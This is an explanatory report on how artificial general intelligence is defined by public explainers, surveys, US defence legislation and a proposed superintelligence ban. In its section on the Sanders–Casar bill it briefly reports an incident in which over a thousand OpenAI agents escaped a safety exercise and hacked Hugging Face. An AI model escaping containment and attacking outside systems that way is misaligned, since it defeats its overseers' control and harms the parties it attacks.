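# Explaining artificial general intelligence to the public: what a plain-language definition should say and why it matters for policy

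## Where the term AGI came from and what it is used for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) most commonly means AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Cognitive tasks are those people do mainly by thinking, such as reading a contract, planning a trip or writing software, so a machine could be AGI without being able to do physical work. The opposite is narrow AI, which does one task or a few related ones. A chess program is the usual example.

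AGI has no official definition. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists whose work led to today's AI, uses the term for AI that is at least as good as people at "nearly all of the cognitive things that humans do", but he does not think there is agreement on what it means (O'Brien, 2024, *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence*). METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, gives a nearly identical definition in its short explainer *AGI* and also warns that others define the term differently.

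### From a paper on war to a company goal

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which discusses how new technology might upset the military balance between states. Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, set three conditions for "advanced artificial general intelligence". The system would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind.

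Gubrud cared about AGI because relying on people limits how fast a country can arm. People get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to fight. A machine that could run a mine, fly a plane or plan a battle in their place would remove that limit, and factories could make copies that didn't need twenty years of schooling. His definition still works well, except that its comparison with the brain's complexity looks odd now that most people judge a system by what it can do.

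The term later spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad, human-level abilities, under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book's date differs between sources. Goertzel gives 2005 in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007.

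The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing rival term, "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin objected to it partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a rude name for something like Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. They also objected because the philosopher John Searle had already attached "strong AI" to a different question, whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

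Deep Blue also helps to explain why some researchers wanted a new term. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games and lost sight of the field's original aim. Pei Wang of Temple University, who helped to organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told O'Brien that the "G" was a signal to people who still wanted to build a thinking machine. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as an insult to everybody else, and points out that the supposedly limited work on games later helped the whole field.

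Companies then adopted the term. DeepMind, which Legg co-founded in London in 2010 and Google now owns, was one of the first to state openly that it intended to build AGI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did so in 2015. Meta, the owner of Facebook, put AGI at the top of its agenda in January 2024, and Amazon's head scientist for the voice assistant Alexa became its head scientist for AGI. Part of the attraction is that the goal can help companies recruit. Jiaxuan You of the University of Illinois expected many researchers to prefer a well-funded laboratory pursuing AGI to a traditional institute. Governments have also begun to mention AGI in strategies and policies, and Mitchell warns that officials could apply those policies differently depending on which definition they use.

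The meaning of AGI narrowed over time. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car" and tell jokes. Robots continued to struggle with tasks like turning doorknobs and doing laundry, and according to Mitchell the common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Readers who picture a household robot when they hear "AGI" are using an older meaning of the term.

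### Generality and performance level

A system's abilities can be described as a long list of tasks with a score beside each. Generality is how many different kinds of task have a score at all, and performance level is how high the scores are, usually in comparison with some group of people. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman, because it has an enormous score for arithmetic and no score for anything else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, were general but weak. They had a score for almost anything a person can put into writing, but most of those scores were poor. Musser uses these two examples in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* to show that generality and performance level are independent.

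In the most common sense of the term, an AGI is a system that can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and do nearly all of them at least as well as people. Goertzel distinguished these two requirements in a formal 2010 paper, calling them "generality of intelligence" and "degree of intelligence". Researchers at Google DeepMind based their 2023 scheme of AGI levels on the same distinction.

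Much of the disagreement over whether AGI exists comes from people weighing the two dimensions differently. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University claimed that AGI was already here because existing language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas regards language as the decisive step. To predict the next word well, a model has to learn a great deal about the world as well as grammar, and after that the range of things a user can ask of it "becomes open-ended". This is a good argument for generality, but it does not show how well the model does any of those things, so it cannot settle the question for someone who uses Hinton's definition.

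Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness objects that how a system acquired its abilities also matters, which the list of scores leaves out. He thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first and would learn better than people do while having read far less.

The human score is also hard to define. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, gives two reasons. People differ so much at any kind of mental work that there is no single human level, and a machine's abilities need not rise together as a person's tend to. One system can be far above people at some tasks and below them at others, and an average score would hide this unevenness.

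Some psychologists would drop the word "general" too. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". Different problems call for different abilities, and some abilities interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goertzel partly agrees, conceding that no real system will ever be totally general. But a definition that counts tasks avoids the objection because it does not assume that a single faculty underlies all the scores.

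### Terms that people confuse with AGI

Superintelligence is AI well beyond the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system that outdid the best chemists, barristers and generals alike would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it is narrow. The idea is older than the term AGI. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes I. J. Good's 1964 definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of mental work. The people who popularised "AGI" expected it to come before superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, and some writers define AGI so demandingly that there is little difference between the two. Keep the Future Human, for example, describes "full" AGI as matching or beating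 top experts at essentially everything, which no human does.

AI is transformative if its effect is a social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cheap narrow systems that together took over most farming, transport and manufacturing would be transformative AI, even though none of them would be AGI. An AGI that its owner kept locked in a laboratory would not be transformative.

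General-purpose AI is AI that can handle many kinds of task, including some its developers did not train it for. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, is an example. The term refers only to the range of tasks a system can handle, so a system with mediocre performance can qualify. "Generative AI" is easily confused with "general-purpose AI" and "AGI", but it refers to tools that produce text, images or sound, whether they handle many kinds of task or only one.

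Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences, such as feeling pain, and it is different from the ability to perform tasks. Most people think dogs are conscious, though dogs can't fill in a tax return, and a machine might do so without experiencing anything. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that the systems he described did not have to be conscious, but Agüera y Arcas still meets people for whom the question about AGI is whether the machine has a soul.

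### Operational definitions and public explainers

An operational definition names the test or measurement that decides whether something qualifies. For example, "a person over 190 centimetres without shoes" is an operational definition of a tall person. OpenAI has described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, lists what a tester would still have to ask: which humans, smarter at what, under what conditions, and with what tools or memory. An operational version would specify all of this and set a pass mark.

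The most common definition of AGI is not operational either. It doesn't list any tasks, "people" could mean typical adults or leading experts, and "nearly all" could mean 90% or 99%. This vagueness is tolerable on a web page for general readers, but it is a more serious fault in a law, where someone has to decide whether a particular system meets the definition.

Operational definitions can be exact and still fail to capture general intelligence. Under the "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine is AGI if it can walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Observers would rarely disagree about the result, but a robot built only to make coffee in strange kitchens would pass, and hardly anyone would call it generally intelligent. A longer list of tasks helps. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and proposed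 success at eight as strong evidence of generality. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, a society of researchers in the field, includes theirs among more than a dozen proposals and finds that no test is generally accepted. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suspects that none ever will be, because the "general" in AGI covers too much for any single test.

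A public explainer, such as IBM's or METR's page on AGI, is a web page or short document that tells non-specialists what a term means. Readers usually want to know what AGI means and whether it exists yet. METR combines the two by defining AGI as "a hypothetical AI system", so anyone who comes to believe that AGI exists will think the definition is wrong.

Some prominent people now believe that AGI has arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought it had reached AGI (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Within days the head of the chipmaker Nvidia agreed, according to the headline of Revell (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and the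 AGI Society pointed out that neither executive had specified a definition or a test.

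## What existing explainers say and who relies on them

People who heard in September 2026 that AGI had arrived and looked the term up would have got quite different answers depending on which page they opened. IBM's page, the longest of the well-known ones, covers the history of the idea, eight kinds of definition and a set of forecasts, and ends with frequently asked questions. METR's paper is shorter, and more than half of it covers what AGI might do, from replacing workers to helping someone make a biological weapon. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* is about a hundred words long and appears on AISafety.info, a site run by specialists and volunteers who want to prevent an AI catastrophe. *Keep the Future Human* is by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and argues against building AGI.

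Reference works offer their own explanations of AGI. Anyone can edit Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), so its wording can change at any time. The University of Edinburgh hosts the *BSL AI Glossary* from British Sign Language Glossaries of Curriculum Terms. Its English text on AGI is a translation of a signed definition. NordVPN's *Artificial general intelligence* is a glossary entry from a company that sells software for private internet browsing. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* is a single paragraph from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI.

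| Explainer | Wording | Comparison group | Does AGI exist? | Date | Sources given | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task" | Human beings; an average person's level is enough | "Hypothetical"; current language models don't qualify | September 2024, updated July 2026 | 18 footnotes | Sells AI products and consulting |
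| METR | "match or exceed human-level capabilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks" | Unspecified; experts in METR's own working definition | "Hypothetical" | None; newest source is from May 2025 | 31 footnotes | Measures AI abilities and risks |
| AISafety.info | "essentially all of the cognitive tasks that humans do" | Unspecified | "Nobody has built AGI yet" | None | None | Wants to prevent AI catastrophes |
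| Keep the Future Human | "essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level" | Top experts | "Full" AGI no, "weak" AGI yes | None; newest system named is OpenAI's o3 | Five footnotes, mostly comments | Opposes building AGI |
| Wikipedia | "matches or surpasses human capabilities across virtually all cognitive tasks" | Unspecified | Nothing in the opening lines | Version of 28 February 2026 | Footnotes throughout | Volunteers write it; sells nothing |
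| BSL AI Glossary | "a wide range of tasks at a level comparable to human intelligence" | Unspecified | "Does not currently exist" | None | None | Teaching resource |
| NordVPN | "a wide range of tasks at a level comparable to humans or beyond" | Unspecified | "Hypothetical" | None | None | Sells privacy software |
| Stanford HAI | "general, human-level (or beyond) ability to learn, reason, and apply knowledge" | Unspecified, with a note that people disagree | No statement | None | None | Researches AI and runs courses on it |

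### Where the explainers agree and where they contradict each other

All eight publishers compare the machine with people and treat generality as essential. None names a test for deciding whether a system qualifies, though Stanford HAI and IBM do tell readers that no accepted test exists. Stanford HAI adds that this makes claims of AGI hard to check.

Existing explainers differ on how many tasks a machine must be able to do to count as AGI. IBM says any task, while Wikipedia, AISafety.info and METR say nearly all cognitive tasks, in varying words. The BSL AI Glossary, NordVPN and Stanford HAI require only "a wide range", which is much easier to meet. Suppose a system translates, drafts letters, writes software and explains tax rules as well as most people do, but loses the thread of any project that lasts longer than a day. It would meet NordVPN's definition because it does a wide range of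 tasks at a human level, but it would probably fail METR's because so much of what people do at work takes longer than a day.

The BSL AI Glossary uses the low bar but also states that AGI doesn't exist. A pupil who compares its definition with the chatbot on their phone could reasonably ask why the chatbot doesn't count. The glossary's only answer is that current AI systems "are designed for specific, narrow tasks", which is true of a chess program but describes a chatbot poorly. IBM also classes "nearly all current AI" as narrow, arguing that a language model's real task is to predict the next word and that everything else it does is close to that task. This argument confuses how developers train a model with what people can use it for. Aguirre disagrees with the narrow label, writing that "general-purpose AI is here", with only its level of ability still in question.

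The publishers also disagree on whom the machine has to match. IBM would count a system with the abilities of an "average, unremarkable person" as AGI. Aguirre's "full" AGI has to equal top experts, and he counts systems at the average human level only as "weak" AGI, citing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024. A reader who combined IBM's comparison group with Aguirre's examples would conclude that AGI has existed since 2024, although IBM says no current language model qualifies. The two positions are compatible if current models fail IBM's "any task" requirement, but a general reader is unlikely to work that out.

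IBM's own wording has a similar problem. The definition at the top of the page fits the later remark about an average person if "human beings" means typical people, but an average person would not meet it if the term includes surgeons and chess grandmasters.

METR's paper starts with the common definition of AGI, then explicitly adopts a different one for the rest of the text: AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even when a project takes months. The passages on weapons, hacking and loss of control are all based on this second definition. A journalist in a hurry could easily take the definition from the first sentence and the dangers from the third page, and so attribute the risks of expert-level AI to AI that meets only the common definition.

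Some of the publishers also consider how a system gets its abilities. Wikipedia, Aguirre, Stanford HAI, NordVPN and the BSL AI Glossary all mention learning or carrying skills over to new problems, and IBM says a true AGI would learn from new experiences as they happen. METR and AISafety.info define AGI only by which tasks a system can do and how well. A model that did every office job superbly, but whose knowledge stayed fixed after training, would count as AGI under these two definitions but would be a doubtful case under the others.

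Existing explainers can also confuse readers about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. METR's working definition excludes it. The definitions from NordVPN, Stanford HAI and the BSL AI Glossary refer to "tasks" without the word "cognitive", so a reader could fairly assume that they include physical tasks such as washing dishes. IBM limits AGI to cognitive abilities in its first sentence but later gives learning to drive a car as an example of something a true AGI could do and current models can't.

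The oddest entry is NordVPN's list of characteristics, which includes self-awareness and emotional understanding. NordVPN says self-awareness "remains a topic of debate", but readers who skim will remember the bold heading and miss the caveat. IBM reports no consensus on whether AGI needs self-awareness, and distinguishes AGI from "strong AI" in the sense of a machine with a conscious mind. But EBSCO's *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, a reference article from a company that supplies libraries, gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI. Students who rely on EBSCO and then read about strong AI in a philosophy class could conclude that a machine without feelings can't be AGI, however much work it does.

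Footnotes help readers check a page, but they don't guarantee that it is right. IBM's page has 18 footnotes and still dates the victory of IBM's Watson computer on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* to 2013 instead of 2011. METR and Aguirre both mention a leaked financial definition of AGI from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, but METR gives it as $100 billion in profits and Aguirre as $100 billion in revenue, which a company could reach years before it made any profit.

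The publishers' interests are barely visible in the definitions but show in the material around them. IBM sells AI and METR warns about it, yet their opening sentences are nearly the same. IBM's text appears beside advertisements for its AI agents and consulting services. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of, combined into one tireless worker on less than the minimum wage, and a footnote describes what the same machine could do for a crime syndicate. His high threshold also suits his argument, since defining AGI as more powerful strengthens the case against building it. He does tell readers that the threshold is very high and that other grades of AGI exist.

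### What researchers and the public know

There is little evidence on how many people know the term, and the best-known figure comes from an informal survey that Leo Gao, an AI researcher who writes as nablatheta, describes in *My hobby*. In a disagreement with friends in late 2024, he claimed that even at NeurIPS, the biggest AI research conference, half the people wouldn't know what AGI was. He then stopped people in the hall at the conference and asked them what the letters stood for. Of the 38 who answered, 63% knew. Wrong guesses included "artificial generative intelligence" and "Amazon general intelligence".

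A sample of 38 is very small. Even if Gao had picked people at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 47% to 77%, and he spoke only to people who were walking around the hall and willing to stop. The organisers, NeurIPS (2025), put total attendance that year at 19,756, including online participants. Gao repeated the exercise in 2025 with 115 people, at a conference that drew about 24,500 to its main site in San Diego. The larger sample cuts the margin of error to roughly plus or minus nine percentage points, but the people he met in the hall may still not represent everyone who attended.

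His question also tests only whether people know the abbreviation. Someone who discusses the idea every week in Chinese or French might not recognise the English letters. Someone else could spell them out correctly without knowing whether the machine has to match an average person or an expert. So 63% is a poor estimate of how many researchers understand the concept, though it shows that a writer can't assume the abbreviation is familiar, even to people in the field.

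*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science and neighbouring fields. Only 16.2% regarded developing intelligent systems as a goal of their research, and 29% thought the language systems of the time were intelligent. The criteria for intelligence they agreed on most were generalisation, adaptability and reasoning. Explainers that mention learning and transfer are therefore closer to how these researchers think about intelligence than explainers that only count tasks. However, the survey was about the word "intelligence", so a respondent could hold all three criteria without having any view on AGI.

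Gao guessed, from informal questions to strangers, that the share of the general public who could say what AGI stands for would round down to zero. When he later paid a polling company to survey Americans, he described superhuman AI without using the abbreviation, which is sensible if hardly anyone knows it. The same polling found that 91% of Americans knew who Elon Musk was, 36% could identify OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 7% could identify Geoffrey Hinton, so a page that cites Hinton as an authority has to explain who he is. Gao's respondents answer online polls in exchange for gift cards, and he weighted their answers to match the US population. He does not name the company because its terms forbid it, so nobody else can check the method.

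YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans online on 7 April 2026 about a related abbreviation, LLM. It told them that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs, then asked what the letters stand for. Only 34% correctly identified "large language model", and 48% were not sure. Age made a large difference, with 60% of Generation Z answering correctly compared with 18% of baby boomers. Daily AI use made less difference, as only 41% of daily users answered correctly.

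A sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three points at best, and YouGov could only ask people not to look up the answer. The result doesn't measure how many people know the term AGI, but it suggests that people can use a technology constantly without learning its vocabulary. In one heading, YouGov reports that more than four in five Americans use AI every day, but its text gives 81% as the share who have ever used it and 18% as the share who use it daily.

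The most reliable of these surveys is about AI in general. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2026. Pew asked them an open-ended question about which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots or a particular brand of chatbot, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models.

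Pew's panel represents the adult population far better than passers-by at a conference do, but its question records only the first association. Someone who answers "ChatGPT" may think of a film robot a moment later. Pew's staff also had to sort thousands of free answers into categories. The same survey found that 48% of adults said they had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but it did not test what they had understood. The Pew, YouGov and Gao polls cover only Americans, while most of the explainers have readers worldwide.

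Even so, the Pew result suggests that an explainer's readers are more likely to have a chatbot in mind than a robot. Many of them know from experience that a chatbot can help with different kinds of task. YouGov's respondents had used theirs to summarise long texts, find recipes, get medical advice and make decisions about their lives. An explainer that opens by saying today's AI only does narrow tasks contradicts these readers' experience. They need an explanation of why a tool that can help with so many things might still fall short of AGI. Of the eight explainers, only IBM's and Aguirre's make much of an attempt to provide one.

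### How explainers reach policy debates

Officials and lawmakers need definitions too. *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025), an explainer from the political news service Bloomberg Government, says the term now guides policy debates, among other things. In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, met in the US Capitol to discuss AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), panelists broadly agreed that the lack of a clear definition makes it harder for policymakers to assess and respond to risks.

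The speakers then added their own definitions. One described AGI as the equivalent of millions of programmers, limited only by computing power. Another spoke of "deception machines" that would leave governments in a permanent fog of war, and a third described a system that could "automate the process of automation". None of these resembles anything in the eight explainers. The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, funded the event, so the participants were probably more worried about AGI than a typical group of officials.

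The clearest case of an explainer being used in a policy debate dates from December 2025. US lawmakers had just published a compromise version of the annual defence bill, which would require the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* covered the story for readers who follow military technology. Its reporter, Jon Harper, quoted the bill's description of the committee's work, then defined AGI by quoting the first sentence of IBM's page, with credit to IBM.

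Harper thus used a sentence from IBM's marketing site to explain a defence bill to his readers. IBM's definition is one of the stricter ones. Readers who took "across any task" literally might have concluded that the committee was preparing for something very remote, when the bill also covered systems that come close to AGI. The case shows only limited influence, because Harper's article gives no sign that the people who drafted the bill had ever seen IBM's definition. IBM kept the sentence when it updated the page in July 2026, so other reporters can still use it.

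The press also takes definitions from official documents. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the commission's definition, in which AGI is "generally defined" as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". AGI is not generally defined this way. Of the eight explainers, only Aguirre's comes close, and the wording fits superintelligence better than AGI. The commission was therefore recommending that Congress race for superintelligence under the name of AGI.

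The same newspaper also has a topic page, *artificial general intelligence*, with a much weaker definition credited to Wikipedia. It requires AGI only to match or surpass people "on a wide range of cognitive tasks". By February 2026 Wikipedia had changed this to "virtually all cognitive tasks", but the newspaper's page keeps the older wording. A reader of The Washington Times could find both the topic page's definition and the commission's, and a system could easily meet the first while falling far short of the second.

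The commission's definition was still in circulation in March 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper on Chinese AI published by the commission, repeats it in a box headed "AI Literacy", with "usurp" softened to "surpass". The box is a small public explainer, and its only source for the definition is the commission's earlier report.

Luong's box does clear up one confusion that the eight explainers don't address. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 is often translated as "artificial general intelligence", but Chinese documents use it for broadly capable AI, without implying that the system equals human intelligence. Luong translates it as "general AI" and connects it with goals such as higher productivity in manufacturing. An American official who reads in translation that China is pursuing "AGI" and looks the term up on IBM's page will picture a machine that can match people at any task, when the Chinese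 plan may be to get more capable software into factories.

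## Definitions in laws, bills and a contract

A legal definition can determine whether a company may sell its product or an engineer goes to prison, so lawyers judge definitions more strictly than readers of a web page do. The legal scholar Jonas Schuett set out six criteria for legal definitions in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023).

A legal definition should fit the purpose of the law. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases it should not, and under-inclusive if it misses cases it should cover. It should also be precise, so that every case clearly falls inside or outside it, and understandable to the people who have to obey it. Officials and judges must be able to check with reasonable effort whether a case qualifies. The definition should also be adaptable enough to keep working as technology changes.

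It is hard to do well on all six. Suppose a city wants to keep weapons off its buses and bans knives with blades over ten centimetres. The rule is precise, and a police officer can check it with a ruler. But it is over-inclusive because it covers a bread knife that a passenger is taking home from the shop, and under-inclusive because it allows a nine-centimetre dagger. A ban on "dangerous objects" would fit the purpose better and would cover weapons nobody has invented yet, but passengers and police would argue about what it meant.

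*Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for lawmakers from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, explains that the US Congress used to let government agencies interpret unclear terms and update them. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision greatly weakened that power in 2024, so Congress now has to get the wording right itself. Mistakes also spread, because the staff who draft bills often copy definitions from earlier laws, even laws with quite different aims.

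### Planning for AGI without defining it

On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to set up a Pentagon committee on AGI. The bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), includes a definition of AGI. Congress then put a very similar committee into the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) does not include the definition.

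| | S. 2604 (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow AI | None |
| Systems to plan for | AGI | Systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI |
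| Strategy for adopting | AGI | "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence" |
| Report due | 31 January 2027 | 31 January 2027 |
| Committee ends | 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2027 |

Rounds's definition is easy to understand and close to the most common meaning of AGI, but it is looser in two ways. "Most" cognitive tasks could mean 51% of them, whereas the common definition requires nearly all. The definition also requires only the "potential" to equal people at those tasks. A model that equals people at 40% of tasks today might reach 60% after another round of training, so its developer could argue either that it already has the potential or that it doesn't. Like most of the public explainers, the bill also left out whose intelligence the system had to match and how to test it.

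Section 1535 mentions AGI four times but never defines it. The only terms it defines are "innovation ecosystem", meaning a regional network of companies, universities and public bodies, and "artificial intelligence", for which it uses the definition in the defence act for fiscal 2019. Adams and colleagues reprint that older definition, a list of five alternative descriptions, and consider it broad enough to cover nearly any intelligent system. One of the five descriptions includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when given data. A spam filter can do that, so the definition doesn't distinguish AGI from ordinary software.

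Leaving the term open does less harm here than it would in a ban, because the committee's job is to study and plan, and no one will be punished if it studies too many systems. It also lets the members adjust their work as the technology changes. But Congress will find it hard to check that work, because officers could comply with the law while writing about very different systems. One could take AGI to mean software that does the job of an average clerk, and write about payroll. Another could take it to mean a machine that plans a military campaign better than any general.

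The act requires the committee to plan for systems more advanced than any existing ones, including those that achieve AGI. This wording assumes that AGI does not exist yet, so it is already out of date for anyone who agrees with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that GPT-6 Astra reached AGI in September 2026.

The act also replaces AGI with a different term in some places. Rounds's bill called for a strategy for adopting AGI, whereas the act calls for one on "advanced or general purpose" AI and leaves that undefined too. General-purpose AI is a much lower standard, which GPT-4 met in 2023. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, summarises this task as a strategy for "advanced AI and AGI". Under the act's wording, the committee can write about chatbots that soldiers could use today, whereas following the summary would lead it to write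 about machines that may not exist yet.

There is little time to settle the matter. The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met. The act doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a briefing within 60 days. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of that report, which is the most likely place for it to say what it thinks AGI means.

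### A ban on superintelligence that could cover AGI

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement also cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

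Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people's mental abilities in a broad range of fields or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The full text of the bill was not yet public. Most explainers would call this AGI, and some would call it less than AGI because it requires a broad range of tasks rather than nearly all of them. OpenAI released Astra on the day the sponsors announced the bill, and if Brockman was right about Astra, it meets this definition of superintelligence.

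The press described the bill differently when the sponsors introduced it on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026), in the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote of a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, also used "exceeds". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, which links to the bill's text, described a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. All four reports are paraphrases. The reporters may have dropped "match" because it doesn't fit the usual meaning of superintelligence, or the sponsors may have raised the threshold after writing the summary.

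The two wordings would ban different systems. The comparison below takes "human" to mean a typical adult, which neither wording specifies.

| System | Sanders and Casar's summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Stan's report: beats people at most tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program that beats every grandmaster | Allowed | Allowed |
| Chatbot that writes, translates and explains tax rules as well as most people but fails at long projects | Probably banned | Allowed |
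| System that equals people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Banned | Allowed |
| System that beats typical adults at nearly all cognitive tasks but not the best experts | Banned | Banned |
| System far beyond the best experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Banned | Banned |

A court that took "human" to mean the best experts would allow much more. The summary's wording would then ban a system that equalled those experts, while the wording in the press would ban only one that outperformed them. Only the press wording, read this way, is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

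Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" would therefore still leave AGI illegal, and the ban might cover weaker systems too. For example, a system that is slightly better than a typical adult at 60% of cognitive tasks and hopeless at the rest would be illegal under both wordings because it beats people at most tasks, although it falls well short of AGI in the common sense. Its developer could also change the percentage by counting mathematics as a hundred tasks instead of one.

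These uncertainties are more serious than the ones in Section 1535 because Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The part about easy modification is especially awkward because a model that was legal when a company released it could become illegal if a stranger later published a simple way to make it much better.

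The bill's second test does not compare systems with people. A system also counts as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which, according to the summary, includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. This test fits the law's purpose better, since a system that is bad at tax returns could still be dangerous. But it is very hard to check, because no safe experiment could show directly that a system could disempower humanity. Officials would have to rely on partial evidence, such as how well the system hacks.

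Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. If the ability to deceive were enough for a ban, the law would be far more over-inclusive than under either version of the main definition, because any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

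Some of the summary's wording resembles an earlier bill, S. 2938, in which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme for advanced AI in 2025. The bill's text on Congress.wiki refers to AI advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Its definition of superintelligence also included matching or exceeding human performance, but a system had to work by itself for long periods and show signs that it could modify itself in ways that escaped human control. The Sanders–Casar summary keeps the comparison with people but omits the other two conditions, so it covers many more systems. Adams and colleagues warn about this kind of change, in which drafters reuse a phrase without the words that used to limit it.

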